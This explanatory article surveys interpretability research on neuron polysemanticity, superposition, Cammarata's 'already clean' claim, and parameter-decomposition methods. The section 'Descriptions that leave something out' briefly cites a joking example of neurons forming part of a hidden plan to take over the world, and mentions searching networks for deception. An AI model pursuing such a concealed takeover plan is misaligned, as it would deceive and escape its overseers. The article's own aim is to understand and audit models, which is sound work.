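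Training doesn't have to follow this incentive. If A is (1, 1) and B is (1, 0), neither has a negative value, so ReLU leaves both unchanged. Later weights can still recover A as the second number and B as the first minus the second. But the first neuron is active for both features, so someone who studied it alone would struggle to say what it is for.

### Three features in two dimensions

Researchers have found many *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

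The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0)

f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the state with that feature's direction. Two directions 120 degrees apart have a dot product of −0.5, so if only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU replaces the two negative readings with zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

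| Active features | Readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme fails when features are active together. Two active features each come out at half strength, and three cancel completely. Whether this matters depends on how rarely the features are active. If each is independently active 1% of the time, two or more are active in only about 1% of the cases where any is, compared with 57% if each is active half the time.

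Larger spaces have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions. A ReLU would let through a positive overlap of 0.04 between two of them, but a small negative bias can remove it. Language has a huge number of rare features, such as the names of particular towns, so superposition seemed a natural way for a language model to store them.

### Polysemanticity without superposition, and the reverse

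Polysemanticity and superposition are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to more than one feature. Superposition occurs when a space represents more features than it has dimensions. If a layer of two neurons represents three features, at least one neuron has to respond to more than one of them, so superposition among neurons makes some neurons polysemantic.

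A layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. If feature A is represented as (1, 1) and feature B as (1, 0), the first neuron responds to both, but the layer has two dimensions for two features, so there is no superposition. A neuron may also seem polysemantic only because nobody has noticed what the inputs that activate it have in common.

Superposition can also exist in the residual stream without making any neuron polysemantic. In the 120-degree example, the two dimensions could belong to the stream, and the three directions could be the weights of three neurons that take it as input. Each neuron would be active for exactly one feature, as long as the features don't occur together. Something similar would have to happen in a real transformer if every neuron stood for a different concept and later layers used them all. In Shazeer's test model, each MLP had 3,072 neurons for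 a stream of 768 dimensions, so the stream would hold far more features than it has dimensions, and at most 768 of the neurons' output columns could be perpendicular to one another.

Finding that most neurons have one meaning would therefore not rule out superposition in the stream. But it could mean that researchers can study an MLP without first training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder. Arora and colleagues point out that such a network reproduces the original activations imperfectly, which leaves an error that nobody can interpret. Its features can also split into several narrower ones, or lose some of their cases to a more specific feature.

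### A hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse-autoencoder features on a simple piece of grammar. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, sees the start of a sentence such as "The parents" and should prefer "are" to "is". In the harder sentences, other nouns come between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", after which the verb has to be singular. The experiment works as follows:

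1. Estimate how much each neuron affects the model's preference for the right verb, using 300 pairs of sentences.
2. Keep the neurons with the largest estimated effects, and set all the others to their average activations.
3. On 40 new pairs, measure how much of the original preference remains.

Suppose the full model favours the right verb by 4 points, and a model with every neuron set to its average favours neither verb. If the model favours the right verb by 3.6 points when only the chosen neurons keep their original values, those neurons have preserved 90% of the behaviour. A second measurement instead sets only the chosen neurons to their averages, which should remove the preference.

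Circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from entries of the MLP output. Arora and colleagues attribute this gap to the activations' privileged basis. Earlier comparisons had used the output to represent "neurons", which made neurons look much worse than they are.

Sparse-autoencoder features still did slightly better than neurons when the researchers estimated the effects with integrated gradients. They closed the gap with a different estimate, which treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by a fixed number. In the earlier example of a gated neuron, the gate turned a sum of 1 into 0.73, so the estimate treats the gate as multiplying by 0.73, even though this factor would change with the input. With this method, about 200 neurons scored almost perfectly on both measurements, and about 100 were enough to control the model's choice. The same neuron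 at two positions in the sentence counts as two neurons here.

The method also worked on questions that require identifying a city's state and then that state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step, the state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer.

A neuron in a small circuit may still have more than one meaning. One that helps with subject-verb agreement could have an unrelated function in computer code, which wouldn't show up in tests on template sentences about athletes and managers. But the experiment shows that, for these tasks, describing the computation in terms of neurons is as compact as using a learned dictionary of features, and it doesn't require training a second network.

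### Cats, cars and V shapes

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made the broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons do have one main meaning. He had helped write the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. When he looked at the neuron's images again, he concluded that their common feature is a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle.

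People can easily find something in common between two lists of images, and annotators found themes in most of the random directions they saw in BERT. The V-shape reading is better than such a theme because it predicts how the neuron will respond to other images. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it stays inactive for a dobermann's face and a snail's shell. A neuron that only detected cats and cars would not be expected to respond to pool tables.

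Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. This is a weaker claim than saying the neuron detects only V shapes. If a V-shaped cat activates the neuron much more than an equally sharp V drawn on paper, then "V shape" leaves out part of what the neuron responds to.

He also reconsidered the original example of superposition, a car detector in InceptionV1 that connects strongly to several dog neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah interpreted these connections as the network storing "car" among the dog neurons for later layers to recover. He reports that no later neuron uses that combination and says he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

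Retraining the network gave more informative evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were now easy to interpret. If they had been mixing concepts because the network was too small, these changes should not have helped. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. Under superposition, a small network should combine unrelated things instead. However, the experiment covers only one family of image classifiers and relies on judgments of what is easy to interpret.

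Cammarata's own explanation for neurons that still seem mixed is *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron gains new meanings related to its earlier ones during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its meanings were unrelated.

### From 1.7% to 90%

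In the essay's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of *neuron poles* have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

Neurons in gated MLPs can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations. Each sign is called a pole, and the audit judges a neuron's two poles separately. The Gemma 2 neuron that ROTATE split into channels, with polarity words at one pole and "until" phrases at the other, could count as two clean poles even though it does two different things. If the 90% applied independently to each pole, both poles would be clean in 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons would still do different things at each pole.

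It makes sense to count a neuron's positive and negative poles separately because a positive activation adds the neuron's output column to the stream and a negative one subtracts it, so later layers can respond differently to the two cases. But "90% of poles" doesn't mean that 90% of neurons stand for one concept.

The figure also depends on which activations the auditor includes and what counts as one concept. Cammarata notes that including weaker activations tends to add related meanings. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether that is one concept or several is partly a matter of definition, as is whether to count the same idiom in two languages once or twice. An imperfect tool can also introduce errors. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the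 word "boat", a pattern the tool missed because it analyzed only preceding text. For strong activations in the samples he examined most closely, Cammarata estimates that about 97% are not arbitrary mixtures.

Many readers compared the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from 2023, when Cammarata worked on an OpenAI project to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL automatically. Zvi Mowshowitz, on the Substack blog thezvi, objects that the two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different models and different ways of counting. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now thinks that, in a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, about 70% have one main meaning.

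| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons examined in GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 | Random sample of 500 |
| What counts as success | A written description predicts the activations well | The neuron has one main meaning |
| Share that succeed | 1.7% | About 70% |

With 500 neurons, chance could move the 70% by about four percentage points either way, far less than the gap between the two rows of results. More importantly, the 2023 test counted neurons whose activations could be predicted well from a description, while the 70% counts neurons with a single meaning. A neuron with one clear meaning could fail the 2023 test because the models of the time described it poorly, or because its weak activations followed no simple rule. A neuron with two unrelated meanings could pass if the description listed both. The rise from 1.7% to 70% therefore combines better tools with a different question, and we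 can't tell from these two figures how much is due to each.

### What goes in and what comes out

A neuron may respond to unrelated inputs and still always have the same effect. Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A description based on its inputs would have to cover both computer security and the Bible. But in both cases the neuron promotes the token "John", which an automated description of the texts that activate it didn't mention.

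This neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative. With the same sign of activation, it can promote "Peter" for another prompt only if its output column contains both names. Output-side polysemanticity would mean that one vector contains two unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

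They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This answers a second old objection to neurons, that each layer might represent concepts in its own way. A third objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. They agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a reader can still follow how the model recalls it.

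The John neuron's output meaning is enough to predict how it affects the next word, but predicting when it will be active requires knowing its inputs. The label "John" helps with that second prediction only if the neuron is active mainly where the name is a plausible next word.

### The companion paper

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published the more technical paper that Cammarata had promised in the essay. In it, Tigges and colleagues study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model whose loss rose 2.9% when they removed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations. They avoid part of the argument over concepts by grouping a neuron's activations by function. They trace which earlier neurons caused each activation and which later neurons it affected, and they call a group with similar causes and effects a *mode*.

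Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Others had several, and Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

They then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used a description to tell text that activates the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
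- A language model predicted the neuron's activation token by token. When the researchers removed the neuron and inserted these predictions where its activation was strong, they recovered 73% of the damage that could be recovered.
- A language model wrote texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is the easiest, because random text is unlikely to resemble what activates a given neuron. A description as broad as "American geography" might do well on it for the Colorado neuron. The second test is harder because it requires the right strength at each token, and the missing 27% shows that a good short description still leaves something out. The third test rules out some descriptions that merely fit the examples, but it gives no evidence about a neuron's rarer modes.

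All three results were best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues argue that those are the ones that matter. They report that neurons have most of their effect above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. But in ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng found that the top 10% of images accounted for only 31% of neurons' effect. The difference may come from the type of model, so the case for ignoring weak activations in language models may not hold for image classifiers.

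### How loose is "one meaning"?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" (IBTimes UK, *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*). He thinks the essay's standard for a neuron with a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

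One of the essay's examples is a neuron for the sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. That might be a real and narrow concept, or it might be a sentence somebody wrote to connect several separate things. With enough effort, people can find a phrase to cover almost any set of texts, and more of these phrases will pass under a looser standard.

Cammarata replies that the number of meanings matters less than why they share a neuron. He would treat a neuron with two or three meanings as having a few grouped meanings, because the network processes those things similarly even if people don't see them as similar. In one frontier model, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found more "pr" words. This is a good answer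 where the shared property can be checked in that way. In other cases, the claim that the network processes two things similarly needs evidence from the network, and the modes in the companion paper are an attempt to supply it. If two kinds of text activate a neuron through the same earlier neurons and have the same later effects, that is a reason to group them regardless of how people describe them.

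By that standard, the evidence supports a more modest conclusion than the essay's title suggests. Most strong activations of most neurons in recent language models can seemingly be described briefly. A minority of neurons have several functions, many have different functions at their two poles, and weak activations are less well understood.

### A smaller share but a larger number

A second group of critics looked at how many neurons a model uses at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the companion paper's sparsity test to 23 open models, measuring the share of neurons each model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. Among the dense models, in which every neuron runs on every token, this share fell as models got larger. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest.

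But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token rose about twentyfold, from 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose in the three other dense families, by a factor of 1.4 to 6. Even if each of those neurons had a perfect one-line description, nobody could read 286,000 lines to understand one token. This is a reason to doubt that large models are easy to understand, but not a reason to doubt that each neuron has one main job.

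The 2.9% allowance isn't negligible either. When Shazeer replaced ReLU with SwiGLU, log-perplexity fell by about 2.4%, and much of the field later adopted the change.

inneratom-ai also questions how far the companion paper's result depends on the type of model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. The companion paper kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts but left alone one expert that runs on every token. Counting that expert too, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, it needed 12%.

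The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert only tokens from chemistry texts, all that expert's neurons will seem to be about chemistry. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai regrouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so the sorting accounted for much of the effect. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where a token's route depends less on which token it is. Cammarata's 90% is less likely to be inflated in this way, because Qwen3-32B has no router and he found dense and mixture-of-experts models roughly similar.

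### Descriptions that leave something out

Nanda also worries that even if people understand part of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times reports his example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

This deliberately silly example illustrates a real problem. Each of the two hidden neurons in the XOR network is easy to describe, but to work out that the output is XOR, we also need to know how the next layer combines them. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups, so nobody can check them all by hand.

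Cammarata replies that neurons constrain each other's interpretation, as the answers in a crossword do. Knowing what a neuron's neighbours mean should make a wrong description of it harder to maintain. He also thinks that a concept such as deception is too vague to search for directly, and that mapping the whole network first would reveal the smaller parts that contribute to it. This approach could make errors rarer, but researchers don't have a complete list of what a network might do, as they would have a known number of squares in a crossword.

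Practical tests show roughly how much single neurons miss. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, choosing them by what activates them and what they add to the output. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, which only requires pushing the output in the right direction, not recognising every case.

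## Should a weight matrix be divided into parts other than neurons?

Dividing a weight matrix into neurons, one per row, is only one of many ways to divide it. Suppose a linear layer has two inputs, two outputs, no biases and this matrix:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 2 |

We could describe the layer as two neurons that each double one input. We could also describe it as one part that adds the sum of the inputs to both outputs, and another that adds their difference to the first output and subtracts it from the second. For the inputs (3, 1), the two descriptions give:

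| | First part adds | Second part adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per input | (6, 0) | (0, 2) | (6, 2) |
| Sum and difference | (4, 4) | (2, −2) | (6, 2) |

Different ways of dividing a weight matrix give the same output for every input because their parts add up to the same matrix, so we can't tell from the weights alone which is better. As the previous section explained, a ReLU is a reason to prefer neurons if it acts on each output. But the matrices in an attention layer have no nonlinearity of this kind, and even an MLP might perform a single function with a pattern spread over many neurons.

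Each part in these descriptions takes the dot product of the input with a direction v, multiplies a direction u by the result, and adds that to the output. As a matrix, the part is uvᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. A part of this form is a *subcomponent*. For the sum, u and v are both (1, 1), and for the difference they are both (1, −1). A neuron's row of weights is also a subcomponent, where v is the row and u is the neuron's own axis.

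### Singular value decomposition

The standard way to write a matrix as a sum of subcomponents is *singular value decomposition*:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The v's have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of the u's. The matrix stretches an input that points along a v by the matching σ, called a singular value. Our example matrix stretches every direction by 2, so any perpendicular pair of directions gives a valid decomposition, including both of the descriptions above.

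If we change one of the 2s to 2.01, the decomposition becomes unique and has one part per input. But such a tiny change is not evidence about what the network does with the layer. A unique answer can also be misleading. If two neurons have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), singular value decomposition gives parts that read roughly (0.85, 0.53) and (−0.53, 0.85). Each part mixes the two neurons, even if each neuron has a clear function, because the v's have to be perpendicular and the rows are not.

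Singular value decomposition also limits the number of subcomponents to the matrix's *rank*, which is the smallest number that can add up to the matrix. A layer that handles features in superposition may need more. For example, the matrix with 2s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere has rank 2, but it is also the sum of three subcomponents. Each one reads one of the three directions from the previous section, which are 120 degrees apart, and writes 4/3 of that direction. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) reports that earlier researchers had limited success using singular value decomposition to find interpretable directions in trained weights.

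### Using the inputs to choose

Singular value decomposition doesn't depend on which inputs the layer receives. If we consider them, we can choose the division that needs the fewest parts for each input.

| Input | Parts needed, one neuron per input | Parts needed, sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (3, 3) | 2 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | 2 | 2 |

If only one input is ever active at a time, dividing the layer into neurons is simpler. If the inputs are always equal or opposite, dividing it by their sum and difference is simpler. If most inputs look like (3, 1), neither division is simpler, and it may be best not to divide the matrix at all.

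*Parameter decomposition* applies this idea to trained networks. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements for the parts:

- They add up to the original weights.
- As few as possible are necessary for any given input.
- We can remove any combination of the unnecessary ones without changing the network's output.
- Each part is as simple as possible. Otherwise, the whole network could count as one part.

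The third requirement excludes parts that only memorise examples. Without it, someone could make a separate part for every training example and learn nothing about how the network works. Suppose the matrix of 2s receives only the inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). We could make one subcomponent that doubles the first input, another that doubles the second, and a third part from what is left of the matrix. The three add up to the original, and each input seems to need only its own subcomponent, since the first subcomponent alone gives the right answer for (1, 0), which is (2, 0). But if we remove only the leftover part, the second subcomponent adds (0.72, 0.96) to that answer and makes it wrong.

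### From gradients to an adversary

The first version, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered for an input. Training then adjusted the parts so that the few highest-scoring ones reproduced the network's output. Each part could span all the network's weight matrices, so storing one took as much memory as the whole network. Gradients can also give a wrong estimate of the effect of removing something, as the earlier example of a ReLU neuron showed.

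Stochastic parameter decomposition, later in 2025, divided each matrix into subcomponents and replaced the gradients with actual removals. It trains a second network to give each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for every input. It then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number m between g and 1:

W′ = Σ m uvᵀ

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 may have any strength from zero to full. Training penalises both high importances and changes in the network's output.

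Random removals can miss rare combinations that badly damage the output. The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore also searches for the values of m that change the output most. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without this search during training, an adversary could find combinations that made the output worse than random.

For example, their language model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word after "The princess lost". They looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would still predict "her", first without an adversary and then with one.

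| Subcomponents treated as necessary | Probability with the rest removed | With the rest at random strengths | With the rest at the adversary's strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents can produce "her" by themselves, but they don't explain what stops the rest of the network from predicting something else. The set of 150 is also incomplete, because the adversary can still lower the probability of "her" to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that many published searches for the part of a network responsible for a behaviour have the same flaw as the search that found the six subcomponents.

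A test with an unrestricted adversary would be too strict. If a network uses superposition, its inactive parts each add a little noise, and most of the noise cancels out. An adversary could keep only the parts whose noise has the same sign, which would make even a good decomposition fail. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same strengths for a whole batch of texts. They say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

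The adversarial version also changes how training measures simplicity. A single subcomponent can do two unrelated jobs, one when its dot product with the input is positive and the other when it is negative, much like a neuron with two poles. To encourage training to split such subcomponents, Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty that is larger for one subcomponent active half the time than for two that are each active a quarter of the time. They still found some subcomponents that did two unrelated jobs.

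### Ten thousand subcomponents

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* studies a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the tables that represent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into subcomponents, allowing up to 38,912. The decomposition used only about 10,000, of which an average of 205 were necessary for each token.

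Keeping only the necessary subcomponents, those with an importance above zero, raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their subcomponents with *transcoders*, wide substitute layers trained to imitate an MLP while using few active units at a time. When the researchers replaced all four MLPs, the subcomponents raised the loss less than transcoders with the same number of active parts, under each of three ways of counting parts. But the transcoders were trained to imitate each layer's output, while the subcomponents were trained to preserve the whole model's output. When both were trained for the same goal, the subcomponents lost this advantage. In one test, the best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.2 and the subcomponents by about 0.4.

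The subcomponents were more consistent than the transcoders, though. Some transcoders were trained on activations from the original model, and others on activations that earlier substitutes had already altered. Each kind did well on the type of activations it was trained on, but the first kind raised the loss by about 3 when used on altered activations. The subcomponents raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in both settings. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders partly learn to compensate for each other's errors instead of reproducing what each MLP does.

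Their method also doesn't keep producing narrower parts when given more capacity. Over an eightfold range of capacity, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count, whereas transcoders used nearly all the units available. But these comparisons don't include neurons, so they can't show whether subcomponents divide an MLP better than neurons do.

The case for subcomponents is stronger in attention layers, which have no neurons. Researchers usually study these layers one attention head at a time, but several heads may perform one function together. In the second layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found one subcomponent that accounts for much of the attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing it reduced that attention, while removing most other subcomponents had little effect.

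### From a verb to a pronoun

One MLP subcomponent in the "princess" example responds to verbs. It is part of W_in in the third layer, and the word "lost" affects it most, through first-layer subcomponents that also respond to verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is strongly active on "do" and on the first "like", which is a verb, but only weakly on the second "like", which isn't, so it doesn't just respond to particular words.

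This subcomponent writes to the pre-activations of the layer's neurons. After the nonlinearity, a subcomponent of W_out reads the neurons' activations and adds a direction to the residual stream, raising the scores of pronouns such as "her". A separate path through attention carries the information that a princess is female. Removing the last subcomponent on that path changes the model's top prediction to "his".

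The nonlinearity complicates this account, as it did with the factors that Voss and colleagues tried, because it acts on neurons. Suppose one subcomponent adds 1 to a ReLU neuron's sum and another adds −1. The first alone would activate the neuron, but the two together would not, so the first's effect depends on the second. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the connections between subcomponents with gradients on a particular prompt. These gradients show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on that prompt, but they aren't enough to calculate the model's output. A preliminary check suggests that most pairs of subcomponents in the first MLP rarely affect the same neurons at the same time, and that they overlap more in the second.

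### Editing by hand

If a subcomponent has only one function, changing what it writes should change that function and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a subcomponent of W_out in the third layer that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" but not when the same character appears elsewhere. They replaced u, the direction it writes, with a multiple of the direction for the token "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The multiple was negative because the subcomponent's dot product with its input is negative on emoticons.

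The edit required no training. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same matrix to make the same change. Fine-tuning on 10 examples affected nearby text less than the manual edit did, but affected other text more. Fine-tuning on 947 examples did better on both. The researchers acknowledge choosing emoticons because the model had several subcomponents devoted to them.

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* calls the edit evidence that the method finds real computational machinery. The edit is better evidence for v than for u, because it shows that v picks out emoticons but discards the original u, so it can't confirm what the subcomponent originally wrote. A hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, offers some further support. It fine-tuned subcomponents of the same model and got better results after switching to the one whose label mentioned only German.

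In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) tested u more directly. In Python code, "import numpy as" usually continues with "np", and "import pandas as" with "pd". In a 12-layer model, they found subcomponents specific to each phrase, then rescaled the u's and swapped them between two matched pairs. The model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", and its predictions hardly changed on most other text. They tried the swap only on these two pairs, and the phrases are short and memorised, which makes them easy to edit.

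### Decomposing only part of a model

Vigouroux and Sharkey's method also needs less computation. It identifies only the subcomponents that matter on chosen inputs and leaves everything else in one large remainder for each matrix. When they applied it to CSS, the code that controls how web pages look, in the four-layer model, it found 1,638 subcomponents and used about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made of only these subcomponents predicted CSS roughly as the original did but failed on other programming languages and on English.

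The number of subcomponents the method finds in a matrix depends on the inputs chosen as well as the weights. For the "numpy" and "pandas" phrases alone, it found 77 subcomponents in the four-layer model, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same phrases. If two subcomponents are always active together in constant proportions on the chosen inputs, the method may merge them.

Both the full and the targeted methods can miss backup mechanisms, like the pair of snow neurons described earlier, because training for the fewest necessary parts favors leaving out one of the two. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network with two such mechanisms, and their method missed many of the subcomponents involved. Someone trying to remove a fact from a network might then delete only one copy of it.

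### Activations as a guide

Cao and colleagues' method, from September 2026, relies more on activations. It trains a sparse encoder, like the first half of a sparse autoencoder, and pairs each of its features with one subcomponent. The subcomponent is switched on only when its feature is active:

ŷ = Σ g (v · x) u

Here g is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise. Training pushes ŷ towards Wx, the matrix's actual output, and also requires the features to reconstruct the model's activations. The learning signal therefore comes from the matrix itself instead of passing through all the later layers.

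The experiments covered one matrix in each of three models. In the main test of interpretability, a language model was given four texts that activated one subcomponent and one text that activated a different subcomponent, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.2.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' method | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
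| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial parameter decomposition | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

They also removed the subcomponents that most affected a chosen feature and measured how well the damage was confined to that feature. In Qwen3 8B, their method did 6.7 times as well as removing random subcomponents, compared with 2.5 times for the transcoder and 0.9 times for the adversarial method. In Gemma 2, the transcoder did better, at 4.3 times compared with 2.7 for their method.

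The adversarial method's poor scores may partly reflect how Cao and colleagues tuned it. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the method is very sensitive to some of its settings, and in their own four-layer model its subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoders on a similar test. The two methods were also designed for different goals. Cao and colleagues don't require their subcomponents to add up to the weights or to be removable in any combination, because they found that these requirements had mixed or negative effects on their scores. They show that a transcoder is a special case of their formula. Their subcomponents are easier to describe, but less certain to be parts of the original matrix rather than of a good imitation.

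Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. In one MLP, they examined a subcomponent of W_in that is active on text about NBC, ABC and Fox. It interacts most strongly with a subcomponent of W_out that is active on news in general and writes to features for newspapers and tabloids. This part of the layer seems to map particular news organisations to the broader topic of news.

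### Size, cost and whether the parts exist

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their model is small, and the 12-layer model that Vigouroux and Sharkey edited, with 85 million parameters outside its token tables, is still tiny by current standards. Cao and colleagues worked with a model of 8 billion parameters, but decomposed only one of its matrices. The full adversarial method also takes a lot of compute. Going by its published dimensions, the network that predicts the subcomponents' importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The decomposition therefore depends on a larger network that nobody has interpreted. The decomposition also isn't fully robust, because a longer adversarial search can still find combinations of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents that severely degrade the model's output.

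It is also unclear whether there is one correct set of parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points, the best-matching v vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.52, and the u vectors 0.48. Transcoders with their usual training scored 0.61 to 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be many equally good decompositions, but note that this suggestion assumes such mechanisms exist at all outside toy networks.

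The method's developers say in *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that it is more or less ready for larger models, but that it would struggle to separate many mechanisms in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. The matrix of 2s has the same problem when its inputs look like (3, 1). Vigouroux and Sharkey describe a small network with a similar matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal instead of 2s. The decomposition divides this matrix into two subcomponents that are always active. Their individual values are meaningless because only their sum affects what the network does.

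## What can be learned from weights alone, without running the network?

Nearly every method so far, even ROTATE, has needed data at some point. In the autumn of 2026, several groups tried to do without data. They printed a small network's weights as text, gave the text to a language model, and asked what the network had learned to do.

Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT started this in November with a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly named the games that four small networks had learned to play (Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway) and the shapes that three image generators draw. However, Kundu points out that most of the tests had only one to four attempts. The post also gives no grading rules and no controls for lucky guesses.

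The games were also fairly easy to recognise. According to Ahmed's *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), the networks' inputs were squares on a board, and the prompt stated what each group of inputs stood for, such as the player or the obstacles. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the test on the same networks in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts. After the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models did no better than chance, so the answers did depend on the weights.

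However, a person can also see where things are on the board from a simple heat map of the first layer's weights. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games of their own. For these games, Astra identified the layout of the board but mostly missed the rules, such as what each action does, and it often named a familiar game instead.

### Reading and recall

Kundu's replication with Claude Opus 5.5 is more careful. Kundu trained new networks, tried most of them three to five times, and wrote the grading rules for each experiment before sending Claude anything. As controls, Kundu also used untrained networks and copies of trained networks with their hidden neurons reordered. Claude could always answer that the weights were random. Reordering neurons along with all their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change what the network computes, so Claude's answer for a copy should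 match its answer for the original.

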